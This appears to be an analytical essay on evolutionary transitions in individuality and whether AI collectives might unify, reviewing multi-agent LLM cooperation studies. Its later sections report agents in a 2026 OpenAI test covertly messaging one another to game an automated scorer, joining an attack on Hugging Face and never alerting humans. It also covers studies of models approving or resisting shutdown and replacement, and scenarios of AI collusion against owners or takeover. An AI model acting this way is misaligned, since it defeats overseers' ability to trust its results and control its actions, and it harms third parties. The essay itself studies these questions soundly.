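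McShea concludes that either humans have not gone far towards becoming parts of a larger individual and probably never will, or they have gone far by a route so different that the usual signs are missing. The first possibility is a forecast about an incomplete transition, which is hard to reconcile with his decision to set such cases aside.

### What if the new individual is made of traditions?

If the route was different, the new individual may not be a society of people. Davison and Michod (2023) suggest in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture* that it began as a group of traditions. Early humans who ate large animals had to find suitable stone, make tools, obtain carcasses and cut them up, and each of these skills was a separate tradition. Toolmaking was of little use without carcasses, so it was unlikely to last or spread without the other traditions. Some chimpanzees also combine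 traditions, using a strong stick to break open a termite mound and a thin one to fish out the termites, but each of these traditions can survive alone.

Davison and Michod think that such a group of traditions, together with the people who practise them, may be a new "bio-cultural" individual. They admit that it lacks some standard features of an individual. The traditions are not clearly divided into those that reproduce and those that do not, and it is hard to say where a large modern group, such as a religion, begins and ends.

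*The transition from animal to human culture* (Andersson and Czárán, 2023) explains how groups of traditions could have reproduced. It starts from a theory of the first living cells, in which a membrane enclosed a mixture of genes. When this "protocell" grew too large, it split in two, and each half received a similar mixture. In the paper's "social protocell", a community of early humans replaces the membrane and its traditions replace the genes. Traditions spread easily within the community but rarely beyond it. When the community grows too large, quarrels split it roughly in half, and each half keeps most of its traditions.

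This kind of inheritance can be quite reliable even if nobody is good at copying. Suppose 40 adults split at random into two groups of 20. If ten of them know how to butcher a carcass, the chance that one group gets none of them is less than one in 2,000. If only three know how, the chance is about 23 per cent. Communities whose traditions helped them grow faster would also split more often, so here growth does lead to reproduction.

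Andersson and Czárán's computer simulation behaved as they had predicted, but they assumed that traditions never pass between communities. They call this an idealisation and note that models of the first cells can still work with some mixing. No one knows how much early communities mixed, and Nejad Kourki objects that the proposal leaves their size unspecified. Small bands exchanged members and ideas freely, while larger groups that shared a language did not act as units.

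He also has a more basic objection, which he applies to Davison and Michod too. A tradition is something people do, so it is more like a trait, such as a wolf's way of hunting, than like a wolf. A bundle of traits does not become an individual just because the traits work well together.

This objection is strong but not decisive. Nejad Kourki's own list of standard transitions begins with independent genes joining to form chromosomes, and a gene is also much simpler than an organism. Genes count because each could copy itself. Traditions can also spread separately, although they need people to copy them. It is still uncertain whether that makes them enough like genes for the theory to apply.

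Davison and colleagues treat people as partners of the new individual, which they call a "sociont", rather than as parts of it. People and the sociont depend on each other, but even if the social protocell hypothesis is correct, it does not mean that people are merging. They place the sociont's origin about 2.5 million years ago, in communities where everyone could meet face to face. In their view, the much larger societies of the past 50,000 to 100,000 years are more like ecosystems than organisms. Because there were fewer of these societies, selection among them probably became weaker. If so, states and empires are not a later stage of the same transition.

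### Stalled on the way to where?

Evolution has no destination, but when Stearns asked whether humans had "stalled", he raised the possibility that they had been moving towards a full transition. Nejad Kourki adds a political concern. If people come to believe that complex societies naturally take away their members' independence, they may stop resisting when it happens, which could make the belief self-fulfilling.

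The facts described as a "partial transition" allow at least three readings:

| Reading | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Over many centuries, people depend more on their societies and compete less within them | No lasting trend once we count collapses as well as record highs |
| A stable intermediate state | Societies pushed towards more or less unity return to roughly where they were | A large change in either direction that lasts |
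| A different kind of thing | Dependence increases without a matching fall in private competition | The measures rise and fall together, as they do among the algae |

Slow progress is the hardest reading to refute, because its supporters can always say that more time is needed. If large states last 250 years on average, there have been only about 20 generations of them. The gene in Yudkowsky's example would need 768 generations, or 192,000 years at that rate. Selection between states at that pace would be almost impossible to see in the historical record, though people can change their institutions much faster.

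The communes give some support to Okasha's idea of a stable intermediate state. Parents at Oneida and in the kibbutzim went back to raising their own children, and most kibbutzim gave up equal pay. Large states have also re-formed many times after others collapsed. But the communes were small and surrounded by ordinary families and labour markets, which might have led them back to these practices regardless of how human societies behave in general. A better test would follow many societies for several centuries after a collapse or a revolution.

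The third reading fits the present evidence best. Of the groups that Carmel and Shavit scored, only humans combine mutual dependence and specialised work without having specialised breeders. Carmel accepts that this mismatch casts doubt on calling the change a transition in individuality.

McShea's scale of smaller steps also gives a mixed result for humans. The alga *Gonium* takes the first step because its cells live as a group. *Volvox* takes the second because it has two types of cell, and the third because its swimming cells form an outer shell, rather like a tissue. McShea does not place humans on this scale. They would take the first step because they live in groups, but not the second, because their bodies do not differ by occupation. Yet they seem to take the third, because an army or a hospital is a specialised part of a society much as a tissue is part of a body.

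On the third reading, "partial" can still describe a single measure, such as how much people depend on others, but it is misleading as a description of how far a society has moved through a transition overall. The evidence for this reading comes from one species at a few points in its history, and new evidence could overturn it. Humans would look much more like a species part-way through the usual kind of transition if the societies whose members depended on one another most also had the least competition over wealth, office and children, and regularly founded new societies that resembled them.

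## Would groups of AI systems meet the same obstacles?

An AI collective is several AI systems, or several running copies of one system, that interact and act on shared tasks. Such collectives might lack some of the obstacles that keep people apart, and so go further towards unification, in which the members merge into one agent with no separate interests. For example, countries hardly ever found new countries that resemble them, but a company can copy a program in minutes, and it can copy a whole department if a set of programs does the department's work.

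| Obstacle in human societies | Why an AI collective might lack it | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Most members are unrelated | Copies of one model start out identical | Different training, memories or instructions |
| Members have their own children | A developer decides which systems to copy | Systems that copy themselves or shape their successors |
| Members can leave | A copy needs someone's computers to run on | Copies that can move to other computers |
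| Members belong to many groups | A copy can spend its whole existence on one task | Copies of one model that work for rival customers |
| Messages are slow and lose detail | Copies can exchange data quickly and exactly | More messages than any member can use |
| Whole groups copy poorly | A company can copy a team with its records and routines | Human staff, who do not come with the copy |

The difference is clearest for reproduction. A running copy of a language model normally ends without descendants, so it is more like a liver cell than a citizen. The stored model is the nearest thing to a germ line. But in April 2026 Szathmáry and his colleagues warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such systems could compete to leave more copies, as free-living cells do. The team recommends controls on replication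 in its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Others doubt that the danger is close. Maarten Boudry describes such AI as "domesticated, not feral" in the title of a reply mentioned in *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on the blog prior probability.

### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that copied minds could form superorganisms. He was writing about emulations, programs that would mimic a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one yet, but he made the same argument for intelligent software in general in the abstract of a talk he gave that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

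An employer could save an emulation when it is rested and focused, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold, since no copy would work while tired. But copies that care about their own survival "would prefer to escape", so the method works best with copies that accept deletion for an aim they share.

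Competition would then favour the willing copies. Emulations are cheap to copy, so their numbers would grow until wages barely covered the cost of computing time. A line of emulations with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to dominate an unregulated market.

He gives two reasons why a mind might accept deletion. Some people think they would survive as long as a sufficiently similar mind carried on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might think deletion is death but accept it anyway, as a soldier may accept dying for her country.

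Deleting the copies would also keep them loyal. An employer could test the saved state exhaustively and replace each copy before experience changed its values. Honeybee workers need policing because they would otherwise lay eggs, but copies like these would have no wish to cheat.

### Does being identical make copies selfless?

Suppose an act makes one copy of an AI system lose 1 unit and another copy gain 1.2. If both copies want as many patients as possible to recover, and the units are recovered patients, the first copy will accept the loss because 0.2 more patients recover overall. If each copy instead values its own continuation, and the units are hours of running time, the first copy will refuse because it loses an hour and gains nothing.

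Identical copies of an AI system might have a common aim, or each might look after itself. Two people who both want to be king have the same ambition, but this makes them rivals. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection would favour an act that takes 1 unit of fitness from an organism and gives 1.2 to its clone, since their relatedness is 1 and 1 × 1.2 is more than 1. Natural selection gave the cells of a body a common interest in the body's reproduction. Developers train AI systems for other purposes, so Hamilton's rule may not predict how identical copies would treat each other.

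Even self-interested copies can sometimes agree. Before the copying, the original expects an equal chance of becoming either copy, so it gains (1.2 − 1) / 2 = 0.1 on average and would accept the deal. Afterwards, the copy that loses 1 would rather break it. Shulman's solution is to change the copies' values in advance. Someone who cares equally about two future copies of herself has a reason to make each care about the other as much as about itself.

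The second copy could also give the first 1.1 of its gain of 1.2, leaving both better off. A deleted copy could not benefit from this transfer, but it could be offered an alternative to deletion. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes "spurs", copies that an emulation makes for a single task. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a spur may exist for only a couple of hours. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) describes a bargain in which the spur works for as little as a few minutes in exchange for a long retirement at a slower speed. Such a bargain secures cooperation without requiring the copies to be selfless.

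An experiment on language models suggests that training can influence which kind of copy results. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of five downloadable models on 1,200 short exchanges about what the word "I" refers to, none of which contained preferences or intentions. They then described a plan to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to an equally capable replacement.

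| What the model learned that "I" refers to | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its weights (the numbers that make up the model) | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of related models | 74% | 28% |
| Its current running process | 11% | 5% |

Without this training, the models identified an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of answers, so being identical did not by itself produce a sense of unity. The gap between 95 and 11 per cent suggests that what a model learns about itself strongly affects its answers. But each version also learned from the exchanges when its "I" would end, which makes the result less surprising. The models were also stating choices in imagined situations, none of which involved giving something up so that another copy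 could gain more.

The models that accepted replacement most readily were also more likely to approve copying themselves. Versions trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved making an extra copy in 42 to 53 per cent of answers, compared with 15 per cent without the training, even though the copy would not improve the work. If models acted as they answered, copies of one model might make sacrifices for one another but still compete with other models for computers.

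### Copies that grow apart

Copies of a model do not stay identical once they start different jobs. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model together with its "harness", which may include memory, tools and instructions, so two agents can share a model but have different objectives. If one copy has instructions to sell a house for as much as possible and another has instructions to buy it cheaply, their aims are opposed from the first message. Further training can make copies differ more deeply. *The Pando Problem* points out that developers can turn one base model into distinctly different characters.

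Ordinary use does not change a language model's weights, so an operator can undo much of this drift by clearing the memory and starting again. Shulman proposed something similar for emulations. But a fresh copy also lacks whatever its predecessor learned, unless someone saved it.

Hanson made this drawback central to his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different tasks become better at them, but it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A superorganism that kept deleting its specialists would stay united but innovate less.

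Hanson also doubts that large groups need shared values. He argues that in animals and human organisations, values are more alike within a brain or a team than across a species or a nation, which suggests that larger groups find it harder to share them. Property, contracts and trade provide many of the same benefits more easily. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its computing time. He expects units somewhat larger than today's, but not a single unit that includes everyone.

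The historical pattern is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because neither animals nor firms could copy a trained mind. He accepts that many workers might be copies of one highly trained emulation, which would make it a bit easier for them to share values. His point about specialists is harder to answer, because it applies to any system whose parts learn different things in different places.

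Unity among copies could also make others distrust them. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that "clans" of copies of one person would have stronger reasons to cooperate than families do. Modern firms and states give up some advantages of strong family clans because clan loyalty would make them less flexible. He expects future organisations to be wary of clans of copies for the same reason. If he is right, organisations might mix copies of different minds, as imperial China sent officials away from their home provinces.

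### A firm that can be copied whole

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies the idea of copying to whole companies. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A larger central copy would keep creating specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. The copies could send one another their internal representations instead of words, which Patel thinks would almost eliminate misunderstanding.

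This would greatly reduce scalar stress. If an AI leader could supervise 1,000 copies, two levels of leaders would reach a million. Human leaders with Johnson's typical six subordinates each would need eight levels. If each level preserved 90 per cent of what matters in a report, 81 per cent would reach the top instead of 43 per cent. But the top copy would still need enough computing power to use the reports of a million others. Patel himself suggests in a footnote that a narrow channel may be useful because the sender has to pick out what matters.

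Patel adds that human firms cannot replicate themselves because nobody can copy their people, whereas an AI firm could copy its staff along with their skills and working habits. In an earlier example, the world's countries produced one useful change every thousand years. If the odds of an improvement were the same, one in a thousand, an AI firm that made 1,000 slightly different copies of itself a year would find one improvement every year. Competition between such firms could then build up complex adaptations, which competition between states probably cannot do.

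Patel is less convincing when he writes that such a firm would have no conflict between its employees' aims and its own. Copies of Pichai would agree about strategy at first, but if each wanted more computing time for its own project, they would compete much as human managers do. Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. He also thinks they would need profits and losses to judge whether their plans were good, so he does not assume that one firm would take over the economy.

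### Agents with different owners

AI collectives might also stay only partly unified for a long time because their members belong to different people. *Code Is the Body* (2026) proposes personal agents shaped over the years by their owners' values, habits and feedback. An agent's descendant would have a copy of that agent's software but start with its own mission, history and private memory. Millions of such agents could share most of their code and still bargain against one another on behalf of their owners.

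Owners would also have reasons to keep their agents apart. Suppose two firms each earn 50, and merging their agents would raise the total to 120. An equal split would give each firm 60, but whichever firm controlled the merged agent might keep everything. Without a guarantee that the money would be shared, both may prefer their separate 50. Shulman suggests that rivals might provide such a guarantee through joint inspection teams. Each side would contribute copies of its agents, and any copy on a team could raise the alarm if someone broke the agreement. He thinks such agreements could eventually combine many superorganisms into a single power. This power might prevent dangerous competition or create a permanent tyranny.

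Agents might also cooperate against their owners' wishes. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* points out that models with a common training history might have similar unwanted goals, which would make them more inclined to coordinate. Copies working for rival firms would belong both to their firm and to the group of copies, as an official belongs to both an office and a family.

If one firm's agents unified completely, they would settle the conflicts among themselves, but their overseer would still have its own interests and people would still compete to control the collective. Patel expects the conflict between a firm's managers and its shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know almost everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. The shareholders may also disagree with one another or with the public about what the agents should do.

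### People and machines as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks a person together with an AI device is much likelier to become a new kind of individual than a human group is. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he judges it highly improbable that human groups will become individuals like beehives. That would require strict rules, imposed from outside, about who may have children with whom and when a group must divide.

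He relies on the idea of ecological scaffolding, in which a group's surroundings make it reproduce before it has evolved any ability to do so. His example is an experiment on red and green bacteria that share small wells. Every 48 hours, researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities, used each one to start two new communities, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture, both colours survived. The researchers' rule made selection act on whole communities, even though the bacteria had not evolved to cooperate.

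A law could do the same for people and AI. It would require everyone to carry an AI device, and every child to receive a new one with the contents of a parent's device. Families would then pass on particular combinations of person and device, and natural selection could favour some combinations over others. Rainey expects that people and their devices would become more dependent on each other until the law was no longer necessary. He worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what the devices pass on.

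Such a law would be simple to write, but its evolutionary effects would probably be slow and easy to disrupt. If a company updated every device once a year, a person would receive about 25 updates before having children. Updates that went to everyone would make the devices more alike, as migration makes human groups more alike, and leave selection less variation to act on.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that a large AI system that never reproduces could still change which people have more children, but would not form a new individual with them. AI systems that reproduced by themselves could become partners of humans, as the ancestors of mitochondria became partners of another microbe. Rainey also suggests that businesses could begin to reproduce if AI held their routines and knowledge. Someone could copy the AI to a new place, where it would recruit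 new people, and competition might favour businesses whose offshoots resembled them most closely. Nejad Kourki's objection that societies rarely reproduce would not apply to such businesses.

Humans might not be in charge of the result. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position. He and the biologist Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*.

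A unit of selection also doesn't have to be a single agent. A business could reproduce and compete as a unit while its staff and its AI still had different goals. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more it would take for a person and an AI to share one mind.

### What can the human case predict?

People have depended on one another for thousands of years without merging, so AI systems might not merge either. The strength of this inference depends on why people have not merged.

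If human biology kept people from completing the transition, their case is weak evidence that groups of AI systems would meet the same obstacles. People have their own children and live mostly among non-relatives, and natural selection gave them appetites that suit this way of life. Copies of an AI system need not have any of these features, so an obstacle that stopped people might not exist for them.

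The human case is a better guide to AI collectives if the obstacles humans met arise in large groups generally. Members who work in different places learn different things, reports lose detail, and those who enforce the rules may use them for private ends. AI collectives could have all these problems, though perhaps in a milder form. Size alone cannot be the cause, because an animal's body unites billions of cells. However, AI agents may take instructions from rival owners, which cells do not.

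It is also possible that humans are not in a transition at all, as McShea and Nejad Kourki suspect, in which case nothing has stalled. Humans would still show that intelligent agents can cooperate on a huge scale without merging, but not that merging is difficult, because there may have been no process pushing them towards it. The human case would then be weak evidence either way. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because the facts about human societies fit the view that they are a different kind of thing better than the view that they are moving slowly through a transition.

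AI collectives could help separate these explanations, because researchers can remove the biological obstacles and keep the others. They could give many copies of one model the same goal but different tasks and information. If the copies still worked against one another, human biology could not be the whole explanation.

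## What have groups of AI agents done so far?

Groups of AI agents often reach agreements that require no one to give anything up, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. Similar training can produce this kind of agreement by itself. Unification would also need members to accept losses because the group gains, as drivers do when they wait at a crossroads so that others can pass. Alternatively, members could no longer regard these as losses.

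### How many agents can agree?

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. They then picked agents one at a time, showed each a list of the others' current opinions and asked it to choose between the two. Each agent had about ten turns.

How a group behaved depended on how strongly its members followed the majority. If *m* is one option's lead (its share of the group minus the other's share), an agent chose that option with a probability of about

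½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and *β* is the strength of the pull. With a *β* of 1, an option that has 60 per cent support attracts about 60 per cent of new choices, so its lead does not grow. With a *β* of 3.5 it attracts 80 per cent. To become unanimous, a group of *N* agents needs a *β* above roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*. In other words, an agent in a unanimous group must break ranks less than about once in *N* choices.

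For most models, the pull of the majority opinion weakened as the group grew. The limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits to Dunbar's number, but the comparison is doubtful because each agent received a complete list of opinions and did not have to know the others.

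All four models are now old, but newer work does not suggest the problem has gone away. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange messages to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer one number to another. Across hundreds of simulations, agreement was unreliable even when every agent was honest, and it became less reliable in larger groups or when a few agents were disruptive. Most failures happened because the group ran out of time, and few groups settled on a corrupted value. Choosing between two options with a full tally in view is probably easier than agreeing on one of many numbers, so the two results do not conflict.

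### When is a team better than one agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using nine models and similar computing budgets. They tested four team designs: agents worked separately and a program joined their answers, a coordinator directed them, they all talked to one another, or they had a coordinator and also talked among themselves. The changes in the table are relative to a single agent's success rate. In financial analysis, for example, the best team raised that rate from 35 to 63 per cent.

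| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (all talk to all) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (all talk to all) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (no communication) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (mixed design) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (mixed design) | −70% |

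The average change was −0.3 per cent, but results differed greatly between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an object in three steps. A team split the same job between an agent that looked up the recipe, one that checked supplies everyone could already see, and one that made the object.

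Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Office tasks are a partial exception. Six kinds of task are too few to tell whether extra agents stop helping because a single agent already does well or because the work is hard to divide.

A single agent keeps everything it has done in one memory, while team members have to compress what they know into messages. This favours using one agent for tasks where each step depends on the last. It is a reason not to divide those tasks among several agents, but little evidence that agents who already have separate jobs would merge.

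Larger teams also use more resources to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building apps used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per agent in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Even eight may be wasteful, since eight agents that each use half as many tokens as one working alone would still use four times as many in total.

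### When cooperation costs something

In these tasks the agents shared the goal of team success, a common interest that the prisoner's dilemma removes. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

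The models in this study, all recent, always defected when they played once without further rules. Their instructions gave them selfish goals, so this is not evidence of what they would do with other goals. But it shows that similar agents don't necessarily cooperate, since two copies of such a model both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, let a mediator decide for them, or sign a contract. Contracts and mediators worked best. If a contract takes 2 from anyone who defects against a cooperator, for example, the defector ends up with 1 instead of 3 and does better by cooperating. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing.

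The researchers also simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, and cooperation under these rules increased. Human institutions work similarly when they make cheating unprofitable. But the players still have separate interests, and most of the models' written reasoning cited their own payoff.

### Do copies cooperate more than strangers?

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine large language models (LLMs) would cooperate with another player when told how similar its decisions were to their own, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100, with most of the change occurring by the time similarity reached 60 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity,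 but never at 100. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random.

A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose both players plan to defect, which would give each a payoff of 1. Let *b* be the chance that if one player changes its plan, the other makes the same change. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other also switches and 0 if not, for an average of 2*b*. This is more than 1 when *b* is more than ½. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice does not *cause* the other's. GPT-5.4 mini often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, so it defected.

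The models' reasoning mostly followed this selfish logic and rarely mentioned the total payoff. Their choices also depended on what they had been told about the other player, whether or not it was true. Some models cooperated more when told only that a similarity score existed, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they tended to find it very similar to their own. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the other player was the same model.

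There is good evidence that many models cooperate more when they believe the other players are like them, but little evidence that actually being copies has this effect. The effect was much weaker in games with more than two players, which is a serious limitation for a theory of large collectives. Each result rests on only ten answers per setting.

Models with a common origin may not behave alike. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed agents in a network where they repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Different model families produced very different levels of cooperation, and altered versions of closely related models also led their groups in different directions.

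### Laws that agents write and then reject

Shared resources are a harder test because selfish choices add up. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource such as a fishery. Better reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation in those experiments. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies much larger groups and warns that a model can do well on ordinary tests but still produce strategies that undermine cooperation when many agents use them. Its agents were anonymous and could not change their strategies during a game, so they could not bargain or punish particular agents.

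Agents that can make rules do not always adopt the ones they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery, wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. A law could fine members who caught too much, move resources between members or remove someone from the group. In the harshest setting, fishing could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them.

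These agents were reluctant to sacrifice themselves or others. In this they differed from the cells of a body, which are shed without a group decision, and from Shulman's copies, which would accept deletion for a common aim. The experimenters could make the agents more or less willing, so their reluctance is not a fixed feature of language models.

### The agents that found one another

The largest example so far was unplanned. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days with help from Redwood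 Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents organised themselves.

Nobody gave the agents a common goal. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and these agents all wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. One agent's passing did not stop another from passing, so agents lost little by sharing a discovery. Most joined the attack in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave reasons of this kind and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

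Within days, the agents divided their labour, though their roles were temporary, unlike the castes of an ant colony. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began handing out work. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Other agents passed on parts of their work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a job that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack, agents settled into "lanes" under new coordinators.

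Agents often understood very terse messages at once, which METR suggests may be because about 95 per cent of them were running the same model. They still had the usual problems of a large organisation. The list of messages grew so long that some agents set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages, much as the officials of Uruk sealed their storerooms. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. The agents had no rival families or inherited ambitions, so human biology cannot be the only cause of such problems.

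### Who made sacrifices, and who refused?

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is the incident's best evidence that the agents cooperated even when their interests conflicted, but the sacrifices were often small. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

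In an invented example, such an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 100 others by 1 percentage point each. The group would gain one expected pass and lose 0.02. The agent would accept if it valued another's success more than one-fiftieth as much as its own. Like a grandmother, it helps others when its own prospects are nearly over. By contrast, an agent that still had a good chance of passing abandoned a planned experiment because it put its own task in too much danger.

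METR noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that also helped with their own tasks. This contrasts with the constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player's gain came at the other's expense, and the instructions were to be selfish.

Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, so most of the roughly 500 board users who took no part were probably not active at the time. METR describes one agent that clearly refused because it judged the activity malicious. Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued, sometimes because their peers were doing it. Agents occasionally restrained one another. When one asked permission to email a real person for access to data, another objected on ethical grounds and the first dropped the idea.

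Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. Shulman's proposed inspection teams, in which any copy could raise the alarm, would need agents that behave very differently.

The scale of participation is well documented, but the agents' motives are less certain. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the records. Those agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. An OpenAI researcher said that the participating agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so their helpfulness may not have arisen spontaneously. How much the teamwork achieved is also unclear, because the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied.

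### Groups without descendants

Most of these groups lasted for only one game or task, and METR studied a period of less than a week. These periods are too short to learn whether agents would stay loyal as their experiences diverged. In the planned experiments, researchers also chose the groups' members and payoffs, and sometimes their roles. Because language models learn from much of the same text, even agents from different companies may agree for reasons that have little to do with belonging to a group.

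None of these collectives reproduced or competed with others to leave copies of itself. In *CoopEval*, selection in the simulated population favoured successful *models*, so it acted on members rather than collectives. A test closer to a transition in individuality would select among teams, as the researchers in Rainey's example selected among wells of bacteria. It would start new teams from the members and records of the most successful teams, discard the others, and repeat this for many rounds. If members then sacrificed more for their team, even when they still had a good chance of succeeding alone, selection among teams would have begun to overcome conflict within teams.
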